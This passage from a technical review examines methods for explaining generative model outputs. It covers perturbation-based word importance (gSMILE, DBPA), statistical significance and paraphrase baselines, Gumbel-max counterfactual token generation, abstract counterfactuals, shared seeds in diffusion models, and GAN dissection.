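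1. It creates many perturbed prompts by deleting or replacing words.
2. The language model responds to the original prompt and to each perturbed one.
3. gSMILE measures the Wasserstein distance Δⱼ between the baseline response and the response to perturbed prompt j. If each response were a pile of earth spread over the embeddings of its words, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other.
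4. It gives each perturbed prompt a weight wⱼ = exp(−(δⱼ/σ)²), where δⱼ is the distance between that prompt and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. Small edits therefore count for more.
5. It fits a linear model, Δⱼ ≈ θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θ_d z_d, by minimising the weighted squared error. Each z shows whether the prompt kept or changed a particular word.
6. It treats the size of each coefficient θ as the importance of that word and displays the results as a heat map.

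As an example with invented distances and equal weights, suppose the response to "What is the meaning of life?" moves by 0.5 when "meaning" is removed from the prompt, by 0.3 when "life" is removed and by 0.6 when both are removed. Removing "meaning" therefore adds 0.5 when "life" is present and 0.3 when it is absent. The linear model gives "meaning" the average of these, 0.4, and gives "life" 0.2, the average of 0.3 and 0.1.

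Removing several words at once can detect the effect of redundant words, which single deletions miss. If removing either of two words alone had no effect but removing both moved the response by 0.6, the model would give each word a score of 0.3. The weights reduce this advantage because prompts with several deletions are further from the original and count for less.

Dehghani and colleagues tested gSMILE on three models from 2023 and 2024:

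| Test | GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUROC) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Stability (Jaccard index) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Consistency (standard deviation, lower is better) | 0.0046 | 0.0663 | 0.0331 |
| Fidelity with 32 perturbed prompts (weighted R²) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 or 0.72 |
| Fidelity with 256 perturbed prompts (weighted R²) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

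The paper gives two different fidelity figures for Claude with 32 perturbed prompts.

For the accuracy test, the researchers labelled the important words, such as "meaning" and "life", in ten prompts and their variations. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen important word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. The figures are high, but the labels reflect what people think should matter, so a faithful explanation would score badly if the model really did respond mainly to "what".

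Dehghani and colleagues also cite the correlation between AUROC and the models' published benchmark accuracy (r = 0.994) as evidence that the explanations are faithful. This correlation comes from three models, two of which have the same AUROC, and with so few points it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A more capable model also need not have more faithful explanations.

The stability test added one irrelevant token to the end of each of ten prompts. The Jaccard index is the number of words that were important both before and after the addition, divided by the number that were important at either time. Two lists of equal length with an index of 0.45 share about 62% of their words, so for Llama and Claude, adding one meaningless token changed more than a third of the list of important words. This is a poor result for a method that mainly produces such lists.

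The consistency test repeated the whole procedure ten times on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" and measured how much each word's score varied. The scores varied very little for GPT-3.5, but the test used only one prompt.

Fidelity is how well the linear model predicts the measured distances. R² is the share of the variation in those distances that the model accounts for. R² fell as the number of perturbed prompts rose, which Dehghani and colleagues describe as a trade-off because the average prediction errors usually got smaller. A simpler reading is that 32 prompts made the linear model look better than it was. Their adjusted R², which allows for the number of words, also fell, from 0.64 to 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.64 to 0.22 for Llama. With 256 prompts, the word scores leave more than half of the variation unexplained for every model. Some of the unexplained variation probably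 comes from interactions between words, and some from sampling noise.

gSMILE does include a check for chance. It pools the embeddings from the baseline and perturbed responses, draws random groups from the pool 100,000 times, and counts how often these groups differ more than the real responses do. It then excludes perturbed prompts whose responses are not significantly different. This has two problems. gSMILE appears to use one response per prompt, so the check can show that two responses differ, but another response to the unchanged prompt might differ just as much. Excluding prompts that barely moved the output also throws away the evidence that some words don't matter.

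In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani (2025) applies gSMILE to models that edit an image according to written instructions. The input image stays the same while the wording of the instruction changes. gSMILE embeds each resulting image with DINOv2 and uses Wasserstein distances between the embeddings in its linear model. With the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", for example, Instruct-Pix2Pix produced snowy scenes when the altered instruction kept "snowing" and scenes without snow when it did not. Dehghani also used Img2Img-Turbo and Diffusers-Inpaint, and evaluated the explanations with the same kinds of tests as for text.

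Keeping the input image fixed limits how much two results can differ by chance. But the distance covers the whole picture, and Mirzaei and colleagues found that InstructPix2Pix tends to change more than the instruction requires. The score for "snowing" could therefore include an unwanted change to a building.

### Comparing many outputs from each prompt

Like Goethals and colleagues, Rauba and colleagues generate several outputs from each prompt, but they also test whether chance could explain the difference. They call their method distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA). It works with any model that can be sampled repeatedly:

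1. Generate k outputs from the original prompt and k from the perturbed prompt.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of baseline outputs. This set of within-group similarities, P₀, shows how much outputs vary when the prompt stays the same.
3. Calculate the similarity of every baseline output to every perturbed output. Call these between-group similarities P₁.
4. Measure how much the two sets of similarities differ.
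5. Shuffle all 2k outputs, divide them into two new groups of k, and repeat steps 2 to 4. Do this B times.

With 20 outputs from each prompt, P₀ contains 190 similarities and P₁ contains 400. If the perturbation has no effect, the two sets should have similar distributions.

In step 4, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) as the effect size. JSD is ½KL(P₀‖M) + ½KL(P₁‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions, P₀ and P₁, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. JSD is zero when the distributions are identical, and it has a fixed maximum.

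The shuffles show how large the JSD would be if the prompt made no difference. The p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles and c is the number with a JSD at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Shuffling needs no further outputs from the model.

DBPA shuffles the outputs, not the similarities. This matters because one unusual output affects every similarity that includes it, so the 590 similarities in the example are far from independent. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method that did shuffle the similarities. The 2025 paper acknowledges that this is not generally valid.

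Testing many perturbations also makes a false positive more likely. If eight perturbations have no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00625 here. Holm's method is less strict but offers the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses Holm's method with a similar shuffling test to compare answers to different versions of a puzzle.

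### What DBPA found

In the first case study, Rauba and colleagues gave models a medical question and added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to have little effect and four others (comedian, child, robot from the future and reviewer for an AI conference) to change the answers. No medical role had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but two of the other roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 and three did on GPT-3.5.

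After correction for eight tests, only the comedian result for GPT-4 is certain to remain significant, with a p-value below 0.001. The conference reviewer result for GPT-4 and the child result for GPT-3.5 may also remain significant, but their p-values are known only to be below 0.01.

Rauba and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that smaller models are less robust because their responses did not follow the expected pattern. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters followed that pattern as well as GPT-3.5 did, with significant effects for three of the non-medical roles and none of the medical ones. For Phi-3-mini, no role had a significant effect, including the comedian. The roles may not have affected its answers, or its answers may have varied too much for the test to detect a change.

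The second case study gave models descriptions of patients and asked for advice based on British guidelines for heart disease. Some changes to a description, such as a different name, should not affect the advice, while others, such as a new diabetes diagnosis, should. Researchers can then compare models by how often each kind of change leads to a significant change in the advice. Phi-3 was the best model if the user accepted a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B was the best at 5%.

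In the third, Rauba and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed the model, using GPT-4 as the reference. Only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 gave responses that differed significantly from GPT-4's.

They also repeated the role test with other ways of measuring similarity and difference. This table shows how many roles had a p-value below 0.05:

| Version of the test | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
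| Embeddings from OpenAI's ada-002, compared by JSD | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Embeddings from Jasper, Stella or Kalm | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| BLEU in place of embeddings | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| ROUGE-L in place of embeddings | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wasserstein distance in place of JSD | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Energy distance in place of JSD | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The finding that medical roles make no difference therefore depends on the choice of measure. The effect sizes are a little more informative. With the three alternative embedding models, the child and comedian roles had effects of 0.23 to 0.48, while the medical roles had effects of 0.02 to 0.09. But the robot role, which should have changed the answers, had an effect of only 0.04 or 0.05.

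Effect sizes also need to be compared with chance. In the original GPT-4 results, "Act as a doctor" had an effect of 0.22, which was not significant, while the comedian role had an effect of 0.32, which was highly significant. A reader who saw only the effect sizes might think the doctor role had about two-thirds of the comedian role's effect, but the 0.22 could be just variation between batches.

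### What a non-significant result means

Rauba and colleagues note that a non-significant result means only that the test found no change in meaning with the chosen measure of similarity, not that the perturbation had no effect. There may have been too few outputs to detect an effect, or the embedding model may not have captured it.

In the 2024 version, their comparisons between models gave an average p-value of 0.10 for GPT-4 and GPT-2, and 0.37 for GPT-4 and MagicPrompt, a small model that writes prompts for image generators. Both models almost certainly answer questions differently from GPT-4, so the test failed to detect the difference.

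To show that a word doesn't matter, a researcher should decide on the smallest effect that would matter, then check that the data rule out effects that large or larger. Suppose a trait appears in 60 of 100 baseline outputs and 57 of 100 perturbed outputs. The difference is far from statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 11 percentage points to a fall of 17. If a fall of 15 points would matter, these outputs can't rule it out.

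Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, use a similar method to score each word of a prompt. They replace a word with its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, generate several outputs for each replacement, and average the resulting distances and p-values. For a prompt about a patient's symptoms, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. They interpret this as a sign that the model is stable, but it could equally mean that the test was too weak, especially since averaging p-values tends to pull them towards the middle and hide real effects.

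They also found that models disagreed about which words mattered. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, and no pair of models exceeded 0.44. This may reflect real differences between the models, but random rankings would also have correlations near zero. To tell these apart, we would need to know how well two rankings from the same model correlate.

### How many explanations would chance produce?

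PCE-1 does not calculate p-values. The following calculation is the author's own and shows how often a fixed threshold would produce false explanations.

Suppose a trait appears in 60% of a model's outputs and none of the prompt's 12 words matters, so the rate stays at 60% whichever word is masked. The search generates ten outputs from each masked prompt, the batch size that Goethals and colleagues used in most of their tests. It treats a word as an explanation if fewer than five of the ten outputs have the trait. For each word, the probability of this happening by chance is

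Σ C(10, i) × 0.6ⁱ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ⁱ for i = 0 to 4, which is 0.166

With 12 words, we should expect 12 × 0.166, or about two, false explanations. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.166)¹², or 89%. If exactly five outputs also counted as low enough, the expected number would rise to 4.4.

This table shows how the result changes with the true rate and the number of outputs, keeping the threshold at half:

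| True rate of the trait | Outputs per masked prompt | Chance of a false explanation for each word | Expected number among 12 words | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0.166 | 2.0 | 89% |
| 60% | 100 | 0.017 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 60% | 200 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 80% | 10 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 7% |

Small batches are much more reliable when the true rate is far from the threshold. Eight of the ten articles for the headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. were right-leaning, which suggests a true rate of about 80%, but a prompt with a true rate of 60% would also produce at least eight such articles out of ten 17% of the time. If researchers pick prompts because their first batch scored highly, some will have lower true rates than that batch suggests. A fresh batch of baseline outputs would help identify them.

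Small batches also miss real effects. If masking a word cut the true rate from 80% to 40%, there would still be a 37% chance that at least five of the ten outputs had the trait, in which case the search would not count the word as an explanation by itself.

A formal test would prevent most false explanations, but it needs more outputs. Fisher's exact test compares the number of outputs with the trait in two batches. With a Bonferroni correction for 12 words, the p-value has to be below 0.0042. With ten outputs per prompt, even the largest possible fall, from six to zero, would not pass, because its one-sided p-value is 0.0054. With 100 outputs per prompt, a fall from 60 to 40 would pass.

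Testing all 12 words this way takes 1,300 outputs, including the baseline. An alternative that needs fewer outputs is to generate ten new ones for each word that seems to be an explanation and keep only the words that pass again. In the 60% example, this cuts the expected number of false explanations from two to 0.33, and the chance of at least one from 89% to 29%. It takes about 20 extra outputs on average. It also discards more of the real explanations, since they have to pass twice.

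### Would any rewording have done the same?

A difference that chance can't explain may still not come from the meaning of the altered word, because models can react to almost any change in wording. Yang and colleagues tested this with 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%. The difference between these rates was not statistically significant, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the model was biased.

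They recommend comparing the effect of each deliberate change with the effect of a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text, because the amount of paraphrasing can itself affect how many answers change. When they increased the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing from 5% to 60%, the proportion of changed answers for one medical question rose from 6% to 14%.

Yang and colleagues then re-examined a study that had found language models to be sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Using 100 patient descriptions, they tested 24 combinations of four kinds of changes, three yes-or-no questions and two versions of Llama 3.1. In 14 combinations, the effect was larger than sampling noise, but in 12 of those it was not significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Drawing more samples from each prompt would not have solved this, because the effects were real but not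 specific to gender or style.

This comparison could also help assess PCE-1's strangest explanations, such as the word "in". If a light paraphrase of the headline reduced the number of right-leaning articles as much as masking "in" did, there would be little reason to single out that word.

The paraphrase test can be too strict because a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning, which makes its effect larger and a real effect harder to detect. With only 100 patient descriptions, the study could also have missed small effects. But the method does detect obvious effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", changing the patient's gender changed the answer in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama, 84 percentage points more than a paraphrase did.

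It can also find subtle effects. Yang and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B biographies of professors and nurses and had it identify the profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 38%. But the model was usually so confident that its answer stayed the same, and the share of changed answers was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases. Counting only changed answers would have made the model look almost unbiased.

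## Generating both outputs from the same random noise

Comparing many outputs from each prompt shows what a perturbation does on average, but not what it would have done to one particular output. Suppose a model given the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" writes a story in which the dog drowns. If we delete "horrible" and run the model again, the dog may live in the new story only because the model drew different random numbers.

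Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, sorts such questions into three levels. Association questions are about what tends to occur together, such as whether sad stories often follow prompts containing "horrible". Intervention questions are about what happens when someone deliberately changes something, such as deleting a word from a prompt. Counterfactual questions are about how a case that already happened would have gone if one thing had been different. To answer one for a generative model, we make the change and rerun the model with the same noise that produced the original output.

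*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) present independently developed ways to do this for text. In an example by Chatzi and colleagues, a chatbot says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. They change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue. With new noise, it thanks the user for asking, but with the original noise it keeps the form of the original sentence and says purple is the colour of lavender.

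### The Gumbel-max trick

A language model gives every token a score called a logit, written ℓ. The probability of a token is exp(ℓ) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ) over the whole vocabulary. Adding Gumbel noise g to each logit and taking the largest total, as described earlier, preserves these probabilities. This is the Gumbel-max trick:

next token = argmax over v of (ℓᵥ + gᵥ)

All the randomness is now in g, so we can keep it fixed while the logits change. Here is an example with three tokens, in which a perturbation alters the logits:

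| Token | Noise | Original logit | Original total | Altered logit | Altered total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Second | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

With the same noise, the original logits select the first token and the altered logits select the second, so the perturbation must account for the switch. With new noise, the altered logits would select the first token 39% of the time, the second 47% and the third 14%, so a rerun could easily have hidden the effect or shown a different one.

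If the logits don't change, neither does the selected token. An unperturbed model therefore reproduces its original text exactly, whereas rerunning it with new noise almost never does for long texts. The trick also has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a different token can replace the original only if the perturbation multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the original token's. If token A goes from 60% to 70% and token B from 40% to 30%, a run that selected A before will select A again.

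Reusing a seed does not always give each token the same noise as before. Chatzi and colleagues change a word partway through a text and have the model continue from there. If they restarted the random-number generator at that point, the continuation would get the noise originally used for the opening words. Their program instead stores the generator's state at every token, so it can recreate the right noise for each position. This takes much less memory than storing a noise value for every vocabulary token at each position.

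### Recovering noise that nobody recorded

Most existing texts come without a record of their noise. Ravfogel and colleagues infer it with a procedure called hindsight sampling, which works through the text one token at a time:

1. Run the original model on the text so far to get the logits.
2. Draw a total for the token that actually appears in the text, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of exp(ℓ).
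3. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the total from step 2.
4. Subtract each token's logit from its total. What remains is the noise.

The altered model then generates its own text with this noise. If that text is longer than the original, the extra tokens use newly sampled noise.

Many sets of noise could have produced the same text. In the three-token example, if the original model produced the first token, hindsight sampling might return the noise in the table, or it might return 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2. With this second set, the altered logits would still select the first token. Across all the noise consistent with the original output, the altered model keeps the first token 58% of the time, switches to the second 33% of the time and to the third 9% of the time. A single recovered counterfactual is therefore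 one sample from the possible answers, and it would be better to draw several.

### Side effects on unrelated text

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to check whether common ways of altering a model also change text that they should not affect. They tested GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and LLaMA3-8b.

They first edited facts with MEMIT, a method that makes small changes to a model's weights. One edited version of GPT2-XL placed the Louvre in Rome, and another placed koalas in New Zealand. They couldn't get MEMIT to work on LLaMA3-8b. They also tried steering, which changes a model's internal values as it runs. One steering method pushed LLaMA3-8b towards truthful answers. Another, which they used on both models, made the internal values for biographies of men resemble those for biographies of women. Finally, they compared LLaMA3-8b with the version that Meta trained to follow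 instructions.

For each comparison, Ravfogel and colleagues took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue each one for up to 25 tokens. They then recovered the noise behind each continuation and ran the altered model with it. They measured the change by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length.

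Few of the sentences had anything to do with the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit should have left almost all of them unchanged. The MEMIT edits came closest to this, with an edit distance of 10 to 15%. Steering and instruction tuning changed the text more. In one pair, instruction tuning turned an Egyptian weightlifter into an Egyptian squash player. Gender steering turned a professor of education into a professor of microbiology.

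The paper also prints five randomly chosen pairs of sentences for each MEMIT edit. In both sets, four pairs are identical and one differs. In the pair that differs for the koala edit, a moth's location changes from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy. Reruns with different noise would not have revealed this effect, since two continuations of the same five words usually differ even without an edit.

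Edit distance can make a small side effect look large. Once one token changes, the model is continuing a different text, and the noise at each later position no longer applies to the same choice. In one biography, gender steering meant to make the text more female changed the professor's university from Chicago to Bern, and later "she" became "he". Reporting where the first difference occurs would help, because it is the only difference that arises after identical text.

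Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the Louvre edit on text it should affect. They collected 75 sentences from the original model that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris, and generated a counterfactual for each. The counterfactual placed the Louvre in Rome in 54.6% of cases and still mentioned Paris in the other 45.4%. This is a harsh test, because three of the 13 prompts already contained the word "Paris".

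The edit also changed other details. In one counterfactual, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues treat such changes as possible side effects. But we would expect a Louvre in Rome to have a different founder, so it's unclear how much of the sentence a perfect edit should preserve.

### Captain Maeve and the fictional census

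Chatzi and colleagues perturbed the text instead of the model. They asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a fantasy story about a captain, and it wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but realizes she has lost everyone she loved. They then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the opening sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the same noise, the next sentence was identical, but the plot later changed and Maeve was reunited with her lost love.

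Changing the name to Maeve produced a reunion in this run, but so did replacing "sea" with "blue". The result therefore doesn't establish that the model gives happier endings to people called Maeve. Deleting "trusty" from "her trusty ship" changed only the last few words. These pairs show that small changes can have large and unpredictable effects.

In a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots, then made two altered versions of each answer by changing one word at a different place in each. This gave 4,000 altered texts for each way of continuing them. Continuations with the original noise were closer to the original text than those with new noise, for both Llama and Ministral-8B-Instruct and across a range of temperatures.

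They also had the models generate fictional census records, of which 114 from Llama and 158 from Ministral were usable. They changed a person's sex or race and regenerated the later entries with the same noise. Most men in Llama's records would have earned the same or less if they had been women, and most women would have earned the same or more if they had been men. Comparing median incomes would have missed this, because the medians for men and women were the same. The effect remained when they kept every other entry before income fixed, so it did not come only from changes in occupation or family. In Ministral's records, Asian American people would have had less education if the record had given another race, and Native American and Native Hawaiian people would have had more.

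These samples are small and lack the comparison with a neutral rewording that Yang and colleagues recommend. The records also came from only three runs of the same prompt per model, so people in the same list may resemble each other.

### The same probabilities can give different counterfactuals

The main objection to this approach is that the Gumbel-max trick is only one way to draw tokens with the right probabilities. Suppose a model answers "yes" to each of two prompts half the time, and decides by tossing a coin. In one version of the model, heads means "yes" for both prompts, while in another, heads means "yes" for the first prompt and "no" for the second. Both versions answer "yes" to each prompt half the time, so nobody could distinguish them by their answers. But if we keep the coin toss fixed and switch prompts, the answer never changes in the first version and always changes in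 the second.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), which is about models that predict the results of actions, uses a similar example to prove that data showing the result of only one action per run can't determine what would have happened under another. The paper also proves that drawing noise from a trained model and reusing it doesn't solve the problem, because the data doesn't determine which noise under one action corresponds to which noise under another.

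The problem affects real samplers. Many programs use inverse transform sampling, which puts the tokens in a fixed order, draws one random number between 0 and 1, and selects the token at which the running total of the probabilities passes that number. The table below returns to the three-token example. It assumes that the original run selected the first token, and gives the chance of selecting each token once the logits change:

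| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| New noise | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Same noise, Gumbel-max | 58% | 33% | 9% |
| Same noise, inverse transform with the order first, second, third | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Same noise, inverse transform with the order first, third, second | 58% | 21% | 21% |

The order of the tokens is arbitrary and doesn't affect how often the model produces each one, but it determines whether the third token could have appeared. When Chatzi and colleagues tried inverse transform sampling on Llama, the counterfactuals were less similar to the original texts than those from Gumbel-max, but more similar than reruns with new noise.

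Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible. They defend theirs partly because it has counterfactual stability, but other methods have that too. They also appeal to a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which people add random noise to the value of each option and pick the highest total. If a language model chose tokens this way, with independent noise from the same distribution for each token, that distribution would have to be Gumbel whenever there were more than two options. But this doesn't give us a reason to think that language models do choose tokens this way.

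If a program actually uses Gumbel-max sampling, as the one by Chatzi and colleagues does, its counterfactuals correctly describe how that program behaves. They are less convincing as evidence of what the model has learned, since a developer could swap the sampler without changing any probabilities. The average difference between prompts does not depend on the sampler, because every correct sampler gives the same probabilities for each prompt. In the census test, the average change in income does not depend on the noise model, but the number of people whose income would have changed does.

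Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we should simply run the model again on the changed prompt. On this view, a language model is meant to be truly random, and the random-number generator is an implementation detail, so the original run is evidence only of what happened with the original prompt. Every new token depends on the prompt, so all of them must be sampled again when the prompt changes. This approach also works with commercial models whose samplers are hidden.

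Beckers adds that a preference for similar outputs is unhelpful in counterfactual explanations, which need the output to change. Reusing the noise would make it harder for a search like CELL to find suitable prompt edits, but it would also prevent many false discoveries. With Gumbel-max, at the first position where the outputs differ, the perturbation must have made the new token more likely relative to the original one. With new noise, a token can change even when the perturbation had no effect. Reusing the noise therefore seems worthwhile for explaining a single output, even if it misses some contrasts, provided that readers are told which sampler the explanation assumes.

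### Preserving meanings instead of tokens

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that token-level counterfactuals always favour the token the model originally chose, even when its meaning has changed. In their example, an AI agent playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene, the agent meets a lion instead, and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, and so to confront the lion, even though it chose "2" the first time in order to hide.

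The abstract counterfactuals method carries the meaning of an action over to a new scene. It classifies the original action, for example as cautious, and infers the noise behind that classification. It uses this noise to estimate how likely a cautious action would be in the new scene. It then samples actions from the model in that scene and gives more weight to those with the right meaning. The method doesn't need access to the model's logits or sampler.

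Pona and colleagues repeated the gender-steering experiment on GPT2-XL with 250 biographies. The person's most likely profession changed in 4% of abstract counterfactuals and 40% of token-level ones. In a test on Reddit comments, they changed the last token of a prompt and checked whether the emotion of the continuation changed. With GPT2-XL, it changed in 2% of abstract counterfactuals and 32% of token-level ones.

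These results are less impressive than they look, because the method deliberately preserves the feature that the test measures. When another language model chose the categories, the emotion test's figure rose to 27%, though the token-level figure also rose, to 54%. A method that holds the profession steady would also hide the change in professions. This is a more serious problem if the aim is to explain what steering does, because that change was one of the side effects that Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to find. Abstract counterfactuals also still depend on an assumption about how noise carries over between contexts, so the objection about noise models applies to them too.

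### Using recovered noise to control similarity

In a newer application, *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) starts from a student's own writing and aims to show the student an improved version. The program recovers the noise g that would have made a language model write the student's text. It then prompts the model for a version that deserves a different score and, at each step, picks the token with the largest ℓ + βg. A higher β keeps the new text closer to the student's.

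The experiments used β values of 0.1 and 0.05. With these values, even an unchanged prompt might not reproduce the original text, so the results are no longer counterfactuals in Pearl's sense and are better understood as guided rewrites.

The best test of the recovered noise is to compare the same trained model with and without it. On summaries by school students, the noise raised similarity to the original from 0.324 to 0.391, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between the intended score and an automatic grader's score fell only slightly, from 0.688 to 0.668. On longer essays, similarity rose from 0.224 to 0.477, but agreement fell from 0.608 to 0.404. The recovered noise clearly carries information about the original text, but preserving more of a text makes it harder to change its quality.

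Four teachers also compared the program's rewrites of summaries with those from a model told to make minimal edits. They found the program's version closer to the original in 64 comparisons and the other version closer in 39, with 97 ties. The program had extra training as well as the noise, so we can't credit this result to the noise alone.

### Sharing a seed in image generators

For a diffusion model, both runs in a same-noise pair start from the same noisy image. If the sampler adds more noise at later steps, that noise must also be the same in both runs. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Determinism of Randomness*, note that changing only the seed can greatly alter an image's composition, quality and how well it matches the prompt.

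The starting noise may affect the image more than the later noise does. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* switched seeds partway through a run of 40 steps and saw no visible effect on the image. However, it used DDIM, a sampler that in its standard setting adds no noise after the start, so the test is weak evidence about samplers that do.

Several studies suggest that the starting noise influences the layout of the final image. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) compared eight seeds using prompts for four objects, covering eight kinds of object and eight backgrounds. Each seed had its own areas where objects tended to appear. This held for both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and PixArt-α, which has a different architecture. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that images of a lion and a cat from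 the same seed often have a similar pose, colour gradients and composition, but may differ in details of meaning.

These are tendencies across many images, and a particular scene may still change, as the failures described in *Prompt-to-Prompt* show. Anyone who relies on a shared seed can check how much it helps by measuring how similar the two layouts are in same-seed pairs, and then in pairs that use the same two prompts but different seeds. If the same-seed layouts are no more alike, sharing the seed has not helped preserve the layout.

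One seed is also not enough to measure an effect, even when that seed preserves the layout. Li and colleagues tested five seeds on prompts that asked for four objects, with 480 images for each seed. The share of images with the right number ranged from 28.3% to 41.0%. With the same seeds and new kinds of objects, the best seed was right 38.3% of the time and the worst 17.5%. A change of wording might therefore appear to ruin the model's counting with one seed and make no difference with another. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* also describes seeds that tend to produce greyscale images whatever the prompt. With one of those, changing "a red truck" to "a blue truck" might seem to have no effect.

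The objection about noise models also applies to images. The starting noise is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so reversing the sign of every number gives equally likely noise. For any given prompt, a program that reversed the signs whenever the prompt contained "old" would produce the same range of pictures as an ordinary program. But its two pictures of the fisherman, with and without "old", would probably have little in common.

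## Removing and swapping parts inside an image generator

We can also make a contrast pair from a single prompt by keeping the noise fixed, setting some internal part of the model to a value we choose, and letting the rest of the computation run. Researchers call this an intervention. Interventions were easy to try in GANs because two runs from the same starting vector always form a same-noise pair.

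Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, switched parts of a generator off and on. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, recorded the values that parts of a generator produced while making one image and inserted them while it made another. Researchers now use both methods on diffusion models, though they usually alter learned features rather than raw pieces of the network.

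### Finding the units that draw trees

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, each trained to generate one kind of scene, such as churches or kitchens. These generators build a picture through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a stack of grids of numbers, and each position in a grid corresponds to a patch of the picture. The fourth layer outputs 512 grids, which they call units. If r is the whole stack at some layer, the picture is x = f(r), where f is the part of the generator after that layer.

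The first step, dissection, looks for units that match a kind of object. The program enlarges a unit's grid to the size of the picture and marks the area where its values exceed a threshold. A separate segmentation model labels the pixels that show trees, tables and so on. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), added up over many pictures:

IoU = area in both the unit's mark and the object / area in either

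One unit in a dining-room generator had an IoU of 0.34 with tables, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint.

The labels agree fairly well with human judgement. In a living-room generator, people consistently used the same word for 201 of the 512 units. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. But dissection can only find things the segmentation model has a name for. For example, it had no label for a unit that reliably drew white bars at the top and bottom of the picture.

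A unit that is active wherever there are trees may not cause them, so the second step is to intervene. Let U be a set of units and P a set of positions in the grid. To ablate the units, Bau and colleagues set their values at P to zero. To insert them, they set those values to k, the units' average values at places where the object appears. This gives two pictures:

x_a = f(0, everything else unchanged)

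x_i = f(k, everything else unchanged)

The average causal effect of U on an object class c is then

δ = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

where s_c is 1 for pixels that show the object and 0 for the rest, and E is the average over starting vectors and positions. Bau and colleagues divide this by how common the object normally is, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones.

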